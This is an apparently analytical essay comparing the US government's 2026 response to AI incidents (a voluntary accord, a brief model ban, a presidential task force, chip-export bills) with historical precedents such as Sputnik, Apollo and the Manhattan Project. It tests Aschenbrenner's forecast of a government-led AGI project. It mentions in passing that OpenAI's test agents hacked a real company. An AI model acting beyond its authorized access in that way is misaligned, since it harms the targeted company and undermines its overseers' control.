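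The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January, but it cannot make law alone. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes sixty votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass most bills. They would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to override a veto. Democrats also disagree about a special committee on AI, because some incoming chairs want to protect their own committees' authority.

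On December 3 members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord and set dates, according to the White House's account, carried by CNA (2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The January date is 194 days after OpenAI's disclosure, while NASA opened 362 days after Sputnik. The companies would be quicker if they kept to the schedule, but a company can write an internal standard much faster than a government can build an agency.

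The closest thing to a new AI law was a set of three bills restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add the bills to the annual defense act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, so the bills had a good chance. Lawmakers had worked on them for months and changed little at the end. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive helped these existing proposals by making the company less popular in Washington.

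### Which event counts as the trigger

If OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 changed officials' minds, the accord followed 70 days later. Other choices give very different intervals:

| Possible trigger | Federal step | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos briefing, April 7 | Executive order, June 2 | 56 |
| Mythos briefing, April 7 | Ban on foreign users, June 12 | 66 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | Accord, September 29 | 75 |
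| OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 | Accord, September 29 | 70 |
| Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, September 12 | Accord, September 29 | 17 |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 | Law on model safety | More than 136, with no law by December 4 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the earlier cases because the accord is too weak to count as the end of the trigger lag, as measured for those cases. The other figures measure how quickly officials could arrange promises. Amodei's essay is a plausible trigger because the September meeting dealt with the same subject, but executives might not have signed anything without the summer's incidents.

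If the warning lag for AI began with the Senate hearings of May 2023, it passed the 38-month lag for the atomic bomb in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion, and has not ended.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main sum of money for each response, and the last column describes the situation roughly five years after the trigger.

| Case | Trigger | Warning lag | Trigger lag | Form of intervention | Money | Statute | Five years later |
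|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | British report, July 1941 | 38 months | 6 months | Government-led project | $2.2 billion | None until 1946 | Federal monopoly on bomb material |
| Railroads | Regulator's report, December 1917 | About 1 year | 3 weeks | Legal compulsion | About $1 billion | Acts of 1916 and 1918 | Owners back in control |
| Steel mills | Strike deadline, April 1952 | A few months | Hours | Legal compulsion | None | None | Owners back in control |
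| Sputnik | Launch, October 1957 | About 3 years | 126 days | Contracts and subsidies | About $2 billion more for defense | Two main acts in 1958 | NASA, ARPA and aid to education |
| Apollo | Gagarin's flight, April 1961 | Over 3½ years | 43 days | Government-led project | $25.8 billion | Yearly spending acts | Spending at its peak |
| September 11 | Attacks, 2001 | Over 6 years | 7 days | Regulation and federal airport screening | $40 billion at first | Several acts | New agencies and wider surveillance |
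| Financial crisis | Lehman's failure, September 2008 | About 8 years | 1 day for the Federal Reserve, 18 for Congress | Ownership stakes and some nationalization | $443 billion | Act of October 2008 | New bank rules, with Fannie and Freddie still under federal control |
| COVID-19 | First reported death, February 2020 | 12 weeks | 13 days for the emergency declaration, 27 for the CARES Act | Mostly subsidies and contracts | $2.2 trillion | CARES Act | Weaker emergency powers in many states |
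| AI in 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | Over 42 months so far | 70 days to the accord, no law yet | Voluntary accord | None announced | None | Unknown until 2031 |

Only AI in 2026 and the steel seizure had neither new money nor a statute. The label "voluntary accord" describes the response to the July intrusion. Treating the whole year as one episode and classifying it by its most coercive step would make it legal compulsion, because of the June ban.

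### What each precedent got right and wrong

The railroad and steel seizures would have prepared a forecaster for the June ban. Officials acted abruptly and used a law in a new way, and the company had its product back within weeks. But Wilson and Truman wanted businesses to keep running, so a forecaster would have had no reason from those cases to expect that a company might obey an order by shutting its product off for everyone.

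Anyone reasoning from the September 11 attacks would have expected the Kill Switch Act to be law by the autumn. The smaller attacks of 1993 and 2000 were a much better guide, because the intrusion into Hugging Face, which killed nobody, also led only to investigations and stalled proposals. But none of the three precedents would have led anyone to expect officials to ask the company responsible to police itself.

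Eisenhower announced a science adviser within 34 days of Sputnik, and Trump announced his Force 75 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In both cases the opposition used the issue against the president, and Congress turned to bills it had already drafted. But a forecaster relying on Sputnik would also have expected a new agency with a budget. Johnson's remark about the House task force points to one reason Congress may find old AI bills harder to revive than old education bills. AI bills may go out of date within two years, which a plan for teaching mathematics did not. Apollo would have misled a forecaster more, since Trump set no goal that the public could check and asked for no money to reach one.

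Anyone reasoning from the atomic bomb would have expected a long delay and private dealings between officials and a few insiders, and the April bank briefing fits that pattern. They would not have expected the public argument of 2026, in which candidates campaigned on AI, because Congress did not know what it was paying for in 1942.

Bessent's meeting also resembled Henry Paulson's with the bank chiefs in October 2008, though Paulson made the banks take capital and Bessent only gave a warning. From the 2008 crisis, one would correctly expect an agency with existing powers to act before Congress, as the Commerce Department did. The crisis is little help in explaining the accord, because the companies that signed it were not seeking a rescue.

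COVID-19 was the worst precedent for predicting the scale of the federal response, since nothing in 2026 resembled the sudden trillions in spending of March 2020. It was a better guide to which level of government would impose restrictions, since voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to limit datacenters. Lau and colleagues think the states, where Democrats will hold 30 governorships, may move faster than Congress.

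A forecaster would have done better relying on the base rates than on any dramatic case, because the base rates made a government-led project unlikely. This is only weak support for using them, since someone who put the chance of such a project by 2035 at 80 percent would also expect a year without one.

### Aschenbrenner's dates so far

Aschenbrenner expected Washington's mood to turn somber in 2026 or 2027. Voters and many members of Congress had become worried by the end of 2026, but Trump told reporters in September that he believed the models would be used for good. Aschenbrenner also expected officials to start asking in those years whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US–China Commission had proposed one in 2024, but by December 2026 the White House was instead discussing auditors with AI companies.

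He predicted that the project would start between late 2026 and 2028. It had not begun by early December, when about 25 months of his window remained. None of the steps he described had happened either. The leading companies had not merged, their researchers had not moved to a secure site, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars.

Versions of the events he thought would frighten officials did occur, which damages his argument more than the missing project does. Mythos could find flaws in software that banks and utilities depend on. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company. US officials suspected that a woman close to the head of the main AI chip supplier had worked for Chinese intelligence. The government responded with a voluntary review, a short ban and an accord.

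Aschenbrenner could answer that these events were too mild. The hackers were a company's own test agents, Nvidia is not a frontier lab, and no mass-casualty AI disaster is known to have occurred. That is reasonable, but it makes his prediction harder to test, since any weak response could be attributed to too small a shock. The outcome could still change. Roosevelt's government had done very little fourteen months after his first briefing on uranium.

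### An early stage or a settled policy

A reader sympathetic to Aschenbrenner could compare the Super Intelligence Force with the Uranium Committee Roosevelt set up in October 1939. Both were small, poorly funded groups that a president created after a warning he only partly accepted. On this reading, the accord is the beginning of something larger. Voluntary commitments have led to binding rules before. In 2023, Biden issued a reporting order for large training runs about three months after AI companies made voluntary promises to his White House.

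The other reading is that the Trump administration prefers self-regulation and will keep it unless a disaster forces a change. Good evidence supports this reading. The Uranium Committee did little because its members doubted that a bomb was possible, until better evidence convinced them otherwise. Trump's stated reason for restraint is that rules could make America lose its lead, so better evidence that AI is powerful might make him more reluctant to impose them. Official caution also slowed the bomb project, whereas AI companies are advancing quickly without federal money.

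The June ban is the main evidence that the administration has no settled policy. The administration cut off access to two models ten days after promising not to license models. Trump also signed a version of the order he had rejected in May. He does seem to prefer self-regulation, but he still intervenes when someone he trusts reports a specific danger.

The two readings differ less about 2027 than they seem to:

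| Event in 2027 | If 2026 resembles 1939 | If self-regulation lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The Force's report, due around February 1 | Proposes modest funds for the government's own testing of models | Endorses the accord and asks companies for further promises |
| The companies' January deadlines | Officials use the results to decide what the government should do itself | Companies mostly comply, and officials cite this as a reason not to legislate |
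| The Democratic Congress | Funds research and testing, perhaps through a stronger body that replaces the Force | Holds many hearings but fails to enact a safety law over Trump's objections |
| Another serious incident | Leads to a larger federal program | Leads to a short ban or a revised accord |
| Government-led AGI project | None | None |

The comparison with 1939 implies that no project will start in 2027. In the original, 27 months passed before Roosevelt's written approval and 38 before the full-scale plants. Counted from the creation of the Force, those intervals end in January 2029 and December 2029. A forecaster who accepts Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent should therefore expect the project Aschenbrenner predicts to start after his window closes, unless officials move faster than Roosevelt's did.

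Federal spending would be the earliest sign of which reading is right. If the Force asks Congress to fund a laboratory that can test the most advanced models without the companies' help, the comparison with 1939 will be stronger. If it relies on auditors whom the companies choose and pay, self-regulation will look more settled, at least until Trump leaves office in January 2029.
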